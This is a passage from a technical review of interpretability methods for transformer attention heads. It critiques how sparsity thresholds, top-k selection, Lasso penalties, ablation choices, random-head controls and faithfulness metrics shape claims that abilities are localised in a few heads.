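In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tested whether the boundaries between heads are meaningful in ViT-B, a vision transformer that classifies images. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads, which together output 768 dimensions per image square, or 64 per head. For each image, they estimated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the predicted class and added up the contributions within each head.

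They measured how unevenly the 12 totals were distributed with the Hoyer index:

Hoyer index = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

Here n is 12 and each x is one head's total. The index is 0 if every head contributes equally and 1 if a single head contributes everything. If three heads contribute equally and the other nine contribute nothing, the index is 0.70.

Some unevenness would arise by chance, so Melander and colleagues also grouped the dimensions at random and calculated the index for those groups. If heads specialised, the real heads should score clearly higher. They scored only slightly higher, and the difference was well within the variation between images. Individual dimensions were much more uneven than whole heads, and those that contributed were spread across heads. The researchers conclude that the heads are "minimally specialized".

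The control is good because it tests what the head adds beyond being a group of 64 dimensions. But the index measures only how unequal the heads' contributions are. If one head detected fur and another detected ears, and both contributed equally to every picture of a cat, the index would show no specialisation. The model only classifies images, so the result may not apply to the language-model heads that find an object when a question mentions it.

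### Storing a skill and passing it on

A head can be critical for a skill that other components store. *Weight Patching* compares a base model with a version of it trained to follow instructions. It first measures how an instruction changes the trained model's residual stream on average, then uses similarity to the direction of this change as a sign that a model has registered the instruction.

They then changed the base model one component at a time, keeping the prompt the same. In one test, they inserted the component's output from the trained model. In the other, they inserted its weights. In both, they calculated how much of the gap between the models this closed:

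share restored = (similarity after the change − base model's similarity) / (trained model's similarity − base model's similarity)

Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the trained one. If inserting a head's output raises the base model's similarity to 0.4, it restores half of the gap. If inserting the same head's weights raises it only to 0.22, that restores 5 per cent. The head's output clearly matters, but most of its effect must come from changes outside the head's own weights.

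The study found that components in early layers were the best candidates for storing the skill, while heads in the middle layers gathered and routed their signals, and later components turned those signals into a response. Ablating the middle heads might stop a model from following instructions, but that would not show that the skill is stored there.

But the weight test can miss some components. A head inserted alone still receives its input from the base model. If its new weights respond only to a signal that other trained components produce, the head will seem to store nothing.

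### Why training might produce shared or specialised heads

Adler (2025) shows in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* that multiple heads can help even when each token needs to attend to only one other. People often explain multiple heads by a token's need to attend to several others at once. In Adler's model, an attention layer must store which items should attend to which, using a fixed total number of key dimensions. If there are many more items than dimensions in the residual stream, the items' vectors overlap and queries partly match the wrong keys.

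This interference grows with the number of relations that each head stores. One large head might have to store 1,000 relations, while ten heads a tenth of the size could store 100 each. Adler proves that splitting the dimensions in this way can let a layer store more relations, and confirms the advantage in experiments, including one that used GPT-2's token vectors. The argument doesn't require the relations in a head to have anything in common. Adler also suggests that storing important relations in several heads could reduce noise, which would help explain why models have redundant heads.

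Whether heads specialise may also depend on how many the model has. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studied small attention models that learned several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task had its own pair, one positive and one negative. With three heads for two tasks, one positive head worked mainly on the first task and one negative head mainly on the second, while the third acted as the negative head for the first task and the positive head for the second. Removing the third head would affect both tasks, even though it has a specific role in each.

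*Specialization of softmax attention heads* uses a simplified model to show how heads can specialise during training. All the heads first learn the same average signal. Small random differences between them then grow, and heads learn the remaining features one after another. Any leftover heads add noise, because softmax weights must add up to one and so a head still copies something when there is nothing useful to copy. A modified softmax that lets heads switch off avoids this.

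These models start with a known number of tasks or features, but nobody knows how many functions a large language model has to fit into its heads. The theories therefore can't predict which outcome is more common, though they explain how either could arise.

### The case for keeping the head

Heads have a clear practical advantage over directions because the architecture defines them. Two researchers who remove the same head in the same way are running the same experiment, whereas the directions they find depend on their method. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang's two directions are nearly at right angles to the two directions of greatest variation, yet deleting either pair destroyed about 90 per cent of the copying.

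Each head also has its own softmax, so its attention pattern is computed separately from those of the other heads. The boundary between heads therefore matters to the computation, even if a head carries a mixture of information. Luger and colleagues expect the true units of attention, if anyone finds them, to look roughly like heads, and they study heads as a stand-in. Even when Jermyn and colleagues let features draw on any mix of heads, the features for induction relied mainly on the known induction heads.

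The strongest argument for analysing heads is that removing them often has selective effects. Removing the five maths heads that Bair and colleagues found among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B greatly reduced the model's performance on school mathematics but barely lowered its scores on general benchmarks. If heads were arbitrary divisions of the model, removing five should slightly damage many abilities. The five heads may also have functions that none of the benchmarks test, but the result shows that some head boundaries match functions closely enough for a researcher to damage one ability and largely spare others.

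## How cutoffs and top-k choices can make heads look sparse

Researchers who claim that a capability is localised usually report the percentage of heads involved, such as 5 per cent. This percentage depends on both the model and the cutoff, the score above which they count a head as important. If scores decline gradually from head to head, researchers can get almost any percentage by moving the cutoff.

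### One thousand heads, three answers

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and each head's importance for some task is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth head is a tenth as important as the first. A cutoff at 10 per cent of the top score selects ten heads, which have only 39 per cent of the total importance. Lowering the cutoff to 1 per cent selects 100 heads, which have 69 per cent. Covering 90 per cent takes about 470 heads. From the same scores, one researcher could correctly report that the task depends on 1 per cent of heads and another that it depends on nearly half.

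Other distributions leave less room for disagreement. The table adds a model in which each head is 10 per cent less important than the one ranked above it, and a model in which all heads matter equally:

| Importance of the 1,000 heads | Heads with at least 10% of the top score | Heads with at least 1% of the top score | Heads needed for 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/rank | 10 | 100 | 473 |
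| Each 10% below the last | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| All equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

The second model is by far the most concentrated, since 22 heads account for 90 per cent of the total. Yet at the 10 per cent cutoff it has twice as many important heads as the first model, so a single cutoff can rank models in the wrong order.

Yang and Li (2026) prove a similar point in *Beyond Sparse Weights* about how one head spreads its attention across tokens. If the scores behind the attention weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the number of weights that stand out grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Covering 90 per cent of the attention still takes about 61 per cent of the tokens.

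Their results also show why 1/rank is a borderline case. If weights fall off more steeply, for example as 1/rank², a fixed number of weights covers 90 per cent of the total, however many weights there are. If they fall off less steeply, the number needed keeps growing. The same arithmetic applies to heads, so a larger model can look sparser than a smaller one that is organised the same way. If importance followed 1/rank in the largest Llama 3 model, which has 16,128 heads, ten heads would still pass the 10 per cent cutoff. Their share of the model's heads would fall from 1 per cent to 0.06 per cent, although covering 90 per cent of the total importance would take about 5,800 heads.

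### Retrieval heads below the cutoff

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average retrieval score is above 0.1, and 3 to 6 per cent of heads pass this cutoff. Another 25 to 52 per cent score between 0 and 0.1, and 45 to 73 per cent score zero.

The combined contribution of the weaker heads depends on where their scores fall between 0 and 0.1. If 4 per cent of heads averaged 0.3 and 40 per cent averaged 0.03, the two groups would copy the same number of tokens in total.

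A stricter definition would count only the heads that copied at least one token in every test. In the long-text version of Llama 2 7B, only 12 heads, or about 1 per cent, did so. The share of heads involved in retrieval could therefore be 1 per cent, 5 per cent or nearly half, depending on the definition.

The weaker heads seem to contribute something, because models could still recover part of the needle after Wu and colleagues masked the heads that scored above 0.4.

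The best evidence for sparsity in these scores may be that roughly half the heads score zero. A cutoff of 0.1 is arbitrary, but a score of zero means that in about 600 tests the head never gave its largest attention weight to the needle token the model was writing.

### Cutoffs in the three probing studies

The Melbourne group's studies of mental functions all describe the important heads as sparse, but they use different scores and cutoffs:

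| Dataset | Importance score | Cutoff for the sparsity claim | Share of heads above it | Heads removed in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogQA | gradient times activation | 0.001 and 0.01 | 3.4% to 6.5% per function | those before the "elbow", 5% to 20% |
| CogVision | probe accuracy | 0.9 | up to about 2% per function, under 7% in total | top 10% |
| CogVSR | gradient times activation | 0.001 | up to about 3% per function, under 9% in total | those before the "elbow" |

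The last two columns describe different groups of heads. In CogVision, for example, about 2 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's heads (16 heads) passed the cutoff for mathematics, but Jiang and colleagues removed the top 78. Any damage from removing 78 heads doesn't show that the model depends on the 16 that passed the cutoff.

For CogQA, Ma and colleagues report that fewer than 7 per cent of heads in Llama-3.1-8B score above 0.001. They then report that the share scoring above 0.01 ranges across functions from 3.42 per cent for inference to 6.45 per cent for retrieval. If both cutoffs were right, almost no heads would have retrieval scores between 0.001 and 0.01, so one cutoff is probably a mistake.

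Ma and colleagues then switch to an elbow rule, which ranks the scores and keeps the heads before the point where the curve flattens. Under this rule, inference has 139 heads, nearly the most of any function, and mathematics has the fewest, 59. They suggest that inference draws on more heads because it is more complex. But under the fixed cutoff, inference has only about 35 heads, which by the same reasoning would make it the simplest of the eight functions.

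An elbow rule finds an elbow in many curves that have no real break, although it seems more objective than a fixed cutoff because it adapts to the scores. One common version draws a straight line from the first point of the curve to the last and picks the point furthest below it. For the 1,000 heads with importance proportional to 1/rank, this rule selects 32 heads. Plotting only the top 200 heads reduces the number to 14, although no score has changed. For the more concentrated model in the first table, the rule selects 45 heads.

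A fixed cutoff of 0.001 has a different problem, because the scale of the scores depends on the classifier. Doubling all of its logits wouldn't change the predicted label but would double every head's score, so more heads would pass 0.001. The same cutoff therefore isn't comparable between CogQA and CogVSR, or even between two models in the same study.

This weakens the claim in CogVSR that spatial heads are especially scarce. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ma and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of heads passed the cutoff for high-level visual perception and for decision-making, and less than 1 per cent for each of the other six functions. The published percentages don't show that spatial perception and relational reasoning, which are among those six, have fewer heads than others in the group, such as mathematics and knowledge recall.

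CogVision's score is easier to interpret, because a probe that guesses is right half the time. But a cutoff of 0.9 excludes a head whose probe is right 85 per cent of the time, which is far better than guessing. The study's map of head scores is also cut off at 0.60, which hides differences between heads that score near chance.

Mathematics is among the functions with the most heads in CogVision's Qwen models, but it had the fewest in four of the six models tested on CogQA. Both papers attribute their counts to the complexity of the functions. A simpler explanation for CogVision's counts may be the number of training examples. The two functions with the most heads, high-level vision and mathematics, also had the most examples (1,262 and 570), and a probe with more examples is more likely to reach 0.9. This explains the vision count better than the mathematics count, since mathematics had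 only slightly more examples than the next function.

### The best of many useless probes

A researcher who tests hundreds of heads will find some that score well by luck. Suppose none of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B carries any information about a function, and the probe on each head guesses at random on 100 test items, half of them positive. The probes' accuracies will average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 784 will have an accuracy of about 0.66, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

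The chance maximum falls as the test set grows:

expected best accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 3.2 × 0.5 / √(number of test items)

With 400 items, the calculated maximum is 0.58. The calculation treats the probes as independent, but in CogVision all heads in a layer share part of their input, so the real maximum would be somewhat lower.

CogVision has between 92 and 336 test questions for each function. If the test sets include an equal number of questions about other functions, as the training sets do, the best probe among heads with no relevant information should score only about 0.56 to 0.62. Luck therefore can't explain heads that score 0.75 or 0.8, let alone those above 0.9, so many more heads could carry some information than Jiang and colleagues count. A probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

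### Choosing the number in advance

Many studies use top-k selection, which takes a fixed number or percentage of the highest-scoring heads instead of applying a cutoff. This is reasonable for choosing heads for an experiment, but it can't show that an ability is sparse, because the researcher decides how many heads to keep before seeing the scores. If all 784 probes performed at chance on 100 items, the top 10 per cent would still contain 78 heads, with an average accuracy of 0.59.

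Removing those heads can show that they matter, especially if removing random heads does less damage. But it doesn't show how much the other 90 per cent matter.

An alternative to top-k is to keep adding items until they reach a chosen share of the total score. *HEART* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, contrasts the two methods for selecting which blocks of a video a head should read. Reaching the target takes many blocks when the scores are nearly equal and only a few when a few scores dominate, so the number selected gives some indication of how the scores are distributed.

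In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) apply a similar idea to heads. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, strings of 200 symbols, each either B or C, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Their search adds heads one at a time, up to 12, and has two targets. Removing the set should eliminate at least 85 per cent of the change, and replacing the heads' outputs with averages from the opposite kind of string should reproduce at least 70 per cent of it.

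One head was enough when all the Bs came first, but three were needed when the symbols alternated and about seven when the order was random. When all the Cs came first, even 12 heads eliminated only 66 per cent of the change. A top-five rule would have selected five heads every time and hidden this variation. The targets of 85 and 70 per cent are also choices, but they set how much of the effect to explain, and a reader can see when a set of heads falls short.

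Another option is to vary k over its whole range. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) ranks heads by how narrowly they focus their attention and keeps the top k, for k from zero to the number of heads in a layer.

### What the L1 penalty can hide

The search for mathematics and coding heads by Bair and colleagues favours sparse results partly because its Lasso regression uses an L1 penalty. They set the penalty's strength to 0.01 and note that a higher value can set every coefficient to zero, which leaves no ranking. The number of non-zero coefficients therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the model.

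The small number of measurements can also make heads look sparse. A Lasso fit generally has no more non-zero coefficients than there are measurements. With 100 masks for Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, it would give at least 924 heads a coefficient of zero even if every head mattered.

Many small effects would be particularly hard to detect. Suppose 200 of the 1,024 heads each contribute one point of GSM8K accuracy. A mask that removes about 20 heads will remove about four of these, so every mask will lower accuracy by roughly four points. The regression will fit that shared drop as a slightly lower baseline. Only differences between masks could identify individual heads, and one point is a single question out of the 100 used in the search. Most of the 200 heads would probably get coefficients at or near zero, and the method would still return a top five.

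The obvious reply is that Bair and colleagues did not rely on the coefficients alone. They removed the heads, and they also compared their method with one-by-one or "greedy" search, which has no penalty. The full version tests the remaining heads again after each removal, while the one-shot version tests each head only once. The table gives the loss, in points, after removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B:

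| Task | Full greedy search | One-shot greedy search | Lasso method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| MBPP | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

Full greedy search found sets of heads that did more damage than the Lasso's on every task, so the large effects aren't a product of the Lasso penalty. This doesn't show that the remaining heads are unimportant, because greedy search also stops at five heads.

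The loss at each step is more informative. In the GSM8K run above, removing the top one, two, three, four and five heads lowered the score by 28.1, 30.7, 33.8, 39.6 and 48.4 points. The first head clearly stands out. But removing the second added only 2.6 points to the loss, while removing the fifth added 8.8, so this run gives no reason to stop at five. Bair and colleagues report diminishing returns when they remove more heads, although any accuracy score must level off as it approaches zero.

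### Curves, shares and concentration indices

A curve of performance against the number of heads removed would settle much of this, provided it includes random heads for comparison. Ma and colleagues published enough results for CogQA to sketch two such curves for Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers are the percentage of answers that stayed close to the original:

| Function | 30 heads removed | 50 heads removed | All heads before the elbow removed | Same number of random heads removed |
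|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 46.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 (118 heads) | 84.7 |
| Mathematics | 67.2 | 70.2 | 66.2 (59 heads) | 83.1 |

Removing the first 30 heads on the list caused the entire drop in mathematics performance. For retrieval, removing the first 30 caused about half of the drop and removing the next 20 had no effect, but removing the rest caused a further large drop. Testing only the top 30 or 50 heads would have missed nearly half of the effect on retrieval.

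It also helps to report how many heads account for a given share of the total effect. Li, Wang and colleagues did this for retrieval in long documents with pictures, and found that 4.4 to 10.2 per cent of heads accounted for half of the total attention score. By this measure, the scores were less concentrated than they would be if importance were proportional to 1/rank. In that case, 24 heads out of 1,000, or 2.4 per cent, would account for half.

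A share of the total is meaningful only if the scores can be added up. Attention scores can be, but the effects of removing heads one at a time often can't, because the total would miss heads that compensate for each other's removal. Negative effects can also distort the total, because heads that hinder a task can cancel out heads that help.

Concentration indices summarise the whole distribution in one number and need no cutoff. A common one is the effective number of heads:

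effective number = (Σxᵢ)² / Σxᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the importance score of head i, which cannot be negative. The result is 1 if a single head has all the importance and 1,000 if 1,000 heads share it equally. It is 34 for the 1/rank model and 19 for the model in which each head is 10 per cent less important than the one before it.

Entropy gives a similar index. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) uses it to describe how a head spreads its attention over tokens. It is zero if all the attention is on one token and equals the logarithm of the number of tokens if the attention is uniform. Entropy can also measure how importance is spread over heads, and its exponential is then an effective number of heads, about 180 for the 1/rank model and 26 for the other.

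By both indices, the 1/rank model is less concentrated, but their values for its effective number of heads differ fivefold. This is because squaring the scores gives the top heads more weight, while entropy is more sensitive to the long tail. An index is therefore useful for comparing models or tasks measured the same way, but it can't replace the curve.

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* also measures performance when only some attention scores are kept. Keeping 1 per cent was generally enough for 95 per cent of normal performance on three sets of benchmarks, although the share needed varied between tasks. This test is more practical than measuring coverage, because a model may need much less than 90 per cent of the attention to answer correctly. However, the test has to be repeated for every task.

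### Null distributions and sensitivity to choices

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing an explanation of a model with those the same method produces when the model's weights are randomised or the data's labels are shuffled. The explanation of the real model should do clearly better. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment that found apparent activity in a dead fish.

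The top result of a search over many heads is the best of many, so it needs to be compared with the best result from each random run. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this comparison for features that a second network learned from a language model's activations. The largest difference in a feature's average activation between two groups of inputs was 31.55. The researchers then shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These differences averaged 1.43, and none came close to the real value.

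The same test would work for probes on heads. One could shuffle the function labels, retrain every probe, and record the best accuracy or the number of heads above the cutoff. Jiang and colleagues repeated their probing with three random seeds and got almost identical scores. Because the labels were the same each time, this shows that the probes are stable but doesn't show what scores chance would produce. Ma and colleagues considered error bars and significance tests unnecessary for CogQA.

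Researchers can also check whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of how GPT-2 small performs the Mary and John task. Mahale combined seven kinds of choice, including the ablation method, the performance measure and the size threshold, to produce 15,840 analyses of which connections between components matter.

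Just under half of the analyses, 7,561, produced a set of connections that met the chosen threshold. A fixed rule then labelled each set by its location in the model and its size. The most common label was "early layers, distributed" (41.1 per cent), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5 per cent). Overall, 49 per cent of the sets counted as distributed, 38 per cent as sparse and 13 per cent as moderate.

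These percentages aren't probabilities that the task is sparse or distributed. More than half of the surviving analyses used one of the four performance measures, because most analyses using the other three were rejected. The study also covers only one small model and counts connections instead of heads. But settings that other researchers had already used supported both a sparse and a distributed description of the same task in the same model.

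Two randomly chosen analyses gave different descriptions 73.2 per cent of the time. Using the same performance measure reduced this to 59.4 per cent, while using the same size threshold reduced it only to 70.7 per cent, so the threshold was not the main cause of disagreement. Among sets of the same size, the descriptions differed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for connections drawn at random, so the sets also contained real information.

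## What removing a head does and does not show

When a head has a high importance score, researchers usually test its role by removing it. The result depends on what replaces the head's output, which other heads serve as a comparison, and how the model's answers are scored. Replacing the output with zeros (zero ablation) tends to overstate the head's importance, because it gives later layers inputs unlike any they processed in training. Removal can also understate the head's importance, because other components make up for the loss (self-repair). There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

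### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a model's performance. The replacement deletes information that later layers need. It can also "spoof" those layers by giving them false information, or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model relied on the component.

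Suppose a head in the Mary and John task signals which name appears twice. Replacing its output with an average over many prompts might remove that signal. Resampling the output from another prompt might instead insert the signal for "Mary" into a prompt where John appears twice, which would hurt the model's performance more than having no signal.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage:

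a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction for prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. Resampling, for example, amounts to drawing a constant at random, so on average it does at least as much damage as the best constant.

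They compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward networks of GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. They also ranked components by counterfactual ablation, a careful form of resampling that replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
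|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable, and Li and Janson attribute that part to spoofing. The rank correlation was also low, so zero ablation can change which heads make a top-k list. But the median component does very little in this task, so zero ablation may inflate the damage less for the heads that matter most. For example, mean-ablating the five maths heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B did almost as much damage as zero-ablating them.

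The choice of replacement value also affects how localised an ability looks. Li and Janson searched for sets of 1,000 connections that could do the Mary and John task with all the others ablated. The best set under optimal ablation had 62 per cent less error than the best under mean ablation, and 88 per cent less than the best under resampling. A small set can therefore look insufficient partly because the replacement values interfere with it.

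They found a similar effect for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They first disrupted the model's information about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. When they used random noise for the disruption, restoring any group of five layers recovered at most 20.2 per cent of the lost probability. When they used an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent, while restoring groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent, down from 7.0 per cent with noise.

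Optimal ablation does not prevent self-repair, since backup heads can still respond to the constant that replaces the head's output. Like mean ablation, it also preserves anything the head contributes equally to every prompt. A low score may therefore mean only that the model did not rely on the parts of the head's output that vary between prompts.

### One set of heads, three replacements

Jiang and colleagues tried three replacements on the heads they had selected in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They scaled the outputs to almost zero, replaced them with the average over sub-questions for a different function, or replaced them with the output on one random sub-question for that other function. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the eight functions, as judged by another language model:

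| Function of the heads | Source of the replacement | Almost zero | Other function's average | Other function's single output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | visual knowledge recall | 2.4 | 37.2 | 17.1 |
| Inference | visual knowledge recall | 0.0 | 3.8 | 14.3 |
| Decision-making | visual knowledge recall | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Language knowledge recall | high-level vision | 57.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
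| Extracting information from text | high-level vision | 63.0 | 35.2 | 35.8 |

Going by the first column of results, the model can do almost no maths without its maths heads but can still recall many facts without its recall heads. With averages from another function, it does better at maths without its maths heads than at recall without its recall heads. These differences are probably not due to chance. The percentages fit tests of about 41 maths steps and 70 recall steps, so correct answers would go from roughly 1 to 15 in maths and from 40 to 7 in recall.

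Replacing the maths heads' outputs with their average over visual-recall steps removes what the maths steps have in common and inserts what is typical of visual recall, so it may combine deletion with spoofing. Ordinary mean ablation would average over maths steps instead, and so keep what they have in common.

The source of the replacement may matter more than the averaging. All three functions that received averages from visual recall did at least slightly better than with outputs near zero, while both functions that received averages from high-level vision did much worse. Swapping the sources would test this. The experiment did not apply the same replacements to random heads, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 10 per cent is specific to the recall heads. The inference result is more dependable because accuracy was below 15 per cent whichever replacement Jiang and colleagues used.

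### Random heads that resemble the selected ones

A random-head control is most useful when the random heads resemble the selected ones in everything except function. They should come from the same layers, because the effects of damage can vary by layer. Their outputs should also be similar in size, because removing a head that writes large vectors disturbs the residual stream more, regardless of its function.

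Wang's results for GPT-Neo show how much a control can matter. Removing the community of 32 heads that contained the model's clearest induction heads destroyed all of the model's ability to copy random tokens (101.3 per cent on Wang's measure). Removing 32 random heads with the same distribution over layers destroyed 97.1 per cent, and removing 32 random heads from anywhere outside the community destroyed 63.5 per cent. The first result is therefore much weaker evidence of localisation than it would seem without these controls. Some layers had too few other heads, so the layer-matched sets included two from the community, but two heads are unlikely to explain such a large effect.

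Wang notes that 43 per cent of the variation in GPT-Neo's residual stream lies along a single dimension, which may make the model fragile, and treats the result as a caveat. The choice of layers also mattered in Pythia-160m. Removing random heads destroyed 6.9 per cent of copying when Wang chose them without regard to layer, and 27.4 per cent when Wang matched their layers to those of the heads being tested.

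Comparing a removal with a single random draw of heads can also mislead. Removing the 24 less prominent heads in GPT-2 small's induction community, for example, reduced copying by 13.5 per cent. Across five random draws matched for number of heads and layer, the median reduction was 5.6 per cent, but one draw reduced copying by 36.1 per cent. Removing the five induction heads had a much clearer effect, reducing copying by 60.8 per cent, against at most 1.4 per cent for any matched draw. None of these draws was matched for the size of the heads' outputs.

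Large removals are harder to interpret even with a control. Jiang and colleagues found that removing up to 10 per cent of heads at random did little harm to Qwen2.5-VL-3B's performance, but removing more than 25 per cent caused a sharp drop. They think random selections this large start to include the heads for particular functions. The selections could also include universal heads, or removing so many heads could do too much general damage.

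### Choosing heads and testing them on the same questions

If researchers pick the heads whose removal does the most damage on a set of questions, those heads will look important on that set even if the damage was due to chance. Suppose that none of a model's 1,000 heads matters for a task, but removing any one of them changes whether ten of 100 answers are right, with gains and losses equally likely. Removing the worst head will then appear to lower accuracy by about nine points, although the expected drop on new questions is zero.

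Testing on new questions of the same kind removes this bias, but the heads could still be tied to the format of the questions. A different dataset that needs the same ability is a better test. The maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B pass this test. Bair and colleagues found them using word problems, and removing them also ruined the model's performance on bare calculations. The function-vector heads also passed when Yin and Steinhardt tested them on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads.

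### Changed wording and wrong answers

In their main removal tests, Ma and colleagues compared each answer with the model's original answer. They counted it as intact if its BLEU score was above 0.8, or if either its ROUGE score or a score for similar meaning was above 0.6. BLEU and ROUGE both measure shared wording. Jiang and colleagues used the same rule alongside their language-model judge.

The rule can fail a correct answer. If a model first answers "No" and then, with some heads removed, answers "That statement is false", the two answers share no words, and the score for meaning may be too low for the second to pass. The rule can also pass a wrong answer. "The train takes 48 minutes" and "The train takes 72 minutes" share four of their five words, so ROUGE computed on single words gives 0.8.

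Removing random heads from Qwen3-8B seemed to spoil about four fifths of its logical-reasoning answers, and rewording is a likely reason. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. By the similarity rule, removing random heads from Llama-3.2-3B harmed maths more than removing the selected heads did, but by COMET, a score developed for judging translations, it did slightly less harm (95.0 against 92.0).

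Errors in the other direction may be just as large. After Jiang and colleagues scaled down the heads for extracting information from text, the similarity rule counted 81.5 per cent of answers as intact, but the judge accepted only 63.0 per cent. Questions with a checkable final answer largely avoid this problem, so the GSM8K result from Ma and colleagues is better evidence than their similarity scores.

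### Necessary parts that do not do the work

A computer cannot add numbers without its power supply, but the power supply does no arithmetic. A test of specificity would show this, because removing the power supply also stops everything else the computer does.

Even when removing a head impairs mainly one capability, that head may not perform the underlying computation. Unplugging a graphics card's power cable stops games but not the word processor, even though the cable draws nothing on the screen. Similarly, Llama models fail at sums without the heads that fetch numbers, but the feed-forward networks do the calculation.

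Showing that a set of heads is also sufficient requires a faithfulness test, and faithfulness scores are very sensitive to the method used.

### How far a faithfulness score can move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the best-known circuit, the set of heads and connections that Wang and colleagues had found for the Mary and John task. Its published faithfulness was 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues obtained different scores with different ablation methods. Some were above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit put the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the full model did, and some were below zero, meaning that it put the wrong name ahead.

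Miller and colleagues found that the score depended on several reasonable choices of method. It was higher when they ablated connections between components instead of whole components, and it was lower when they used resampling instead of averages or when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies and ablated at every position. It also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

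The faithfulness score also depended on whether averaging across prompts came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 logits on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 89 per cent, while calculating a percentage for each prompt (75 and 200) and then averaging gives 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues had averaged the margins first, which gave the lower score in their case as well. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many of the prompts.

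Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. They tested this on tiny transformers, each compiled from a known program, so the right circuit was not in doubt. One transformer reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. It has a connection that matters only because it carries each token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information unchanged, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task. All three search methods recovered the right circuit perfectly when the researchers defined it by resampling, which the methods also used.

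Scores above 100 per cent also occur on other tasks. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model, meaning the circuit's margin was about three and a half times the full model's. This circuit is made of learned features rather than heads. A likely cause of such scores is that the circuit leaves out components that reduce this margin.

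### Measuring faithfulness at many sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to make such results comparable with *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits on the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science, mostly in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each task has separate data for finding circuits, tuning the method and testing the result. A private test set for the Mary and John task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data.

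The benchmark fixes the replacement inputs in advance and defines faithfulness as

f = (circuit's margin − margin with everything ablated) / (full model's margin − margin with everything ablated)

A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, so its score doesn't depend on one cutoff. Mueller and colleagues calculate two numbers from the curve of f against size. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The second is the area between the curve and 1, for which lower is better. It rewards matching the model, including the components that hinder the task.

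Suppose one method's circuits have f = 1.5 when they include up to half of the connections and f = 1 when they include more, while another method's circuits have f = 1 at every size. The first method scores better on the first measure (1.25 against 1), but the second scores better on the second measure, where lower is better (0 against 0.25). An earlier study could therefore have called either method more faithful.

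The methods that did best either use gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each component or learn which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, it helped to combine several methods and to filter out components whose contributions were unstable.

The benchmark clearly improves on measuring faithfulness at a single circuit size, but its scores are a poor guide to how sparse an ability is. Most claims of localisation involve circuits with less than 5 per cent of the connections, and these account for only a twentieth of the area. A method that needs 5 per cent of connections to match the model would therefore score almost as well as one that needs 1 per cent. The benchmark also tests circuits by keeping them rather than removing them, so its scores do not show what the model could do without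 them.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

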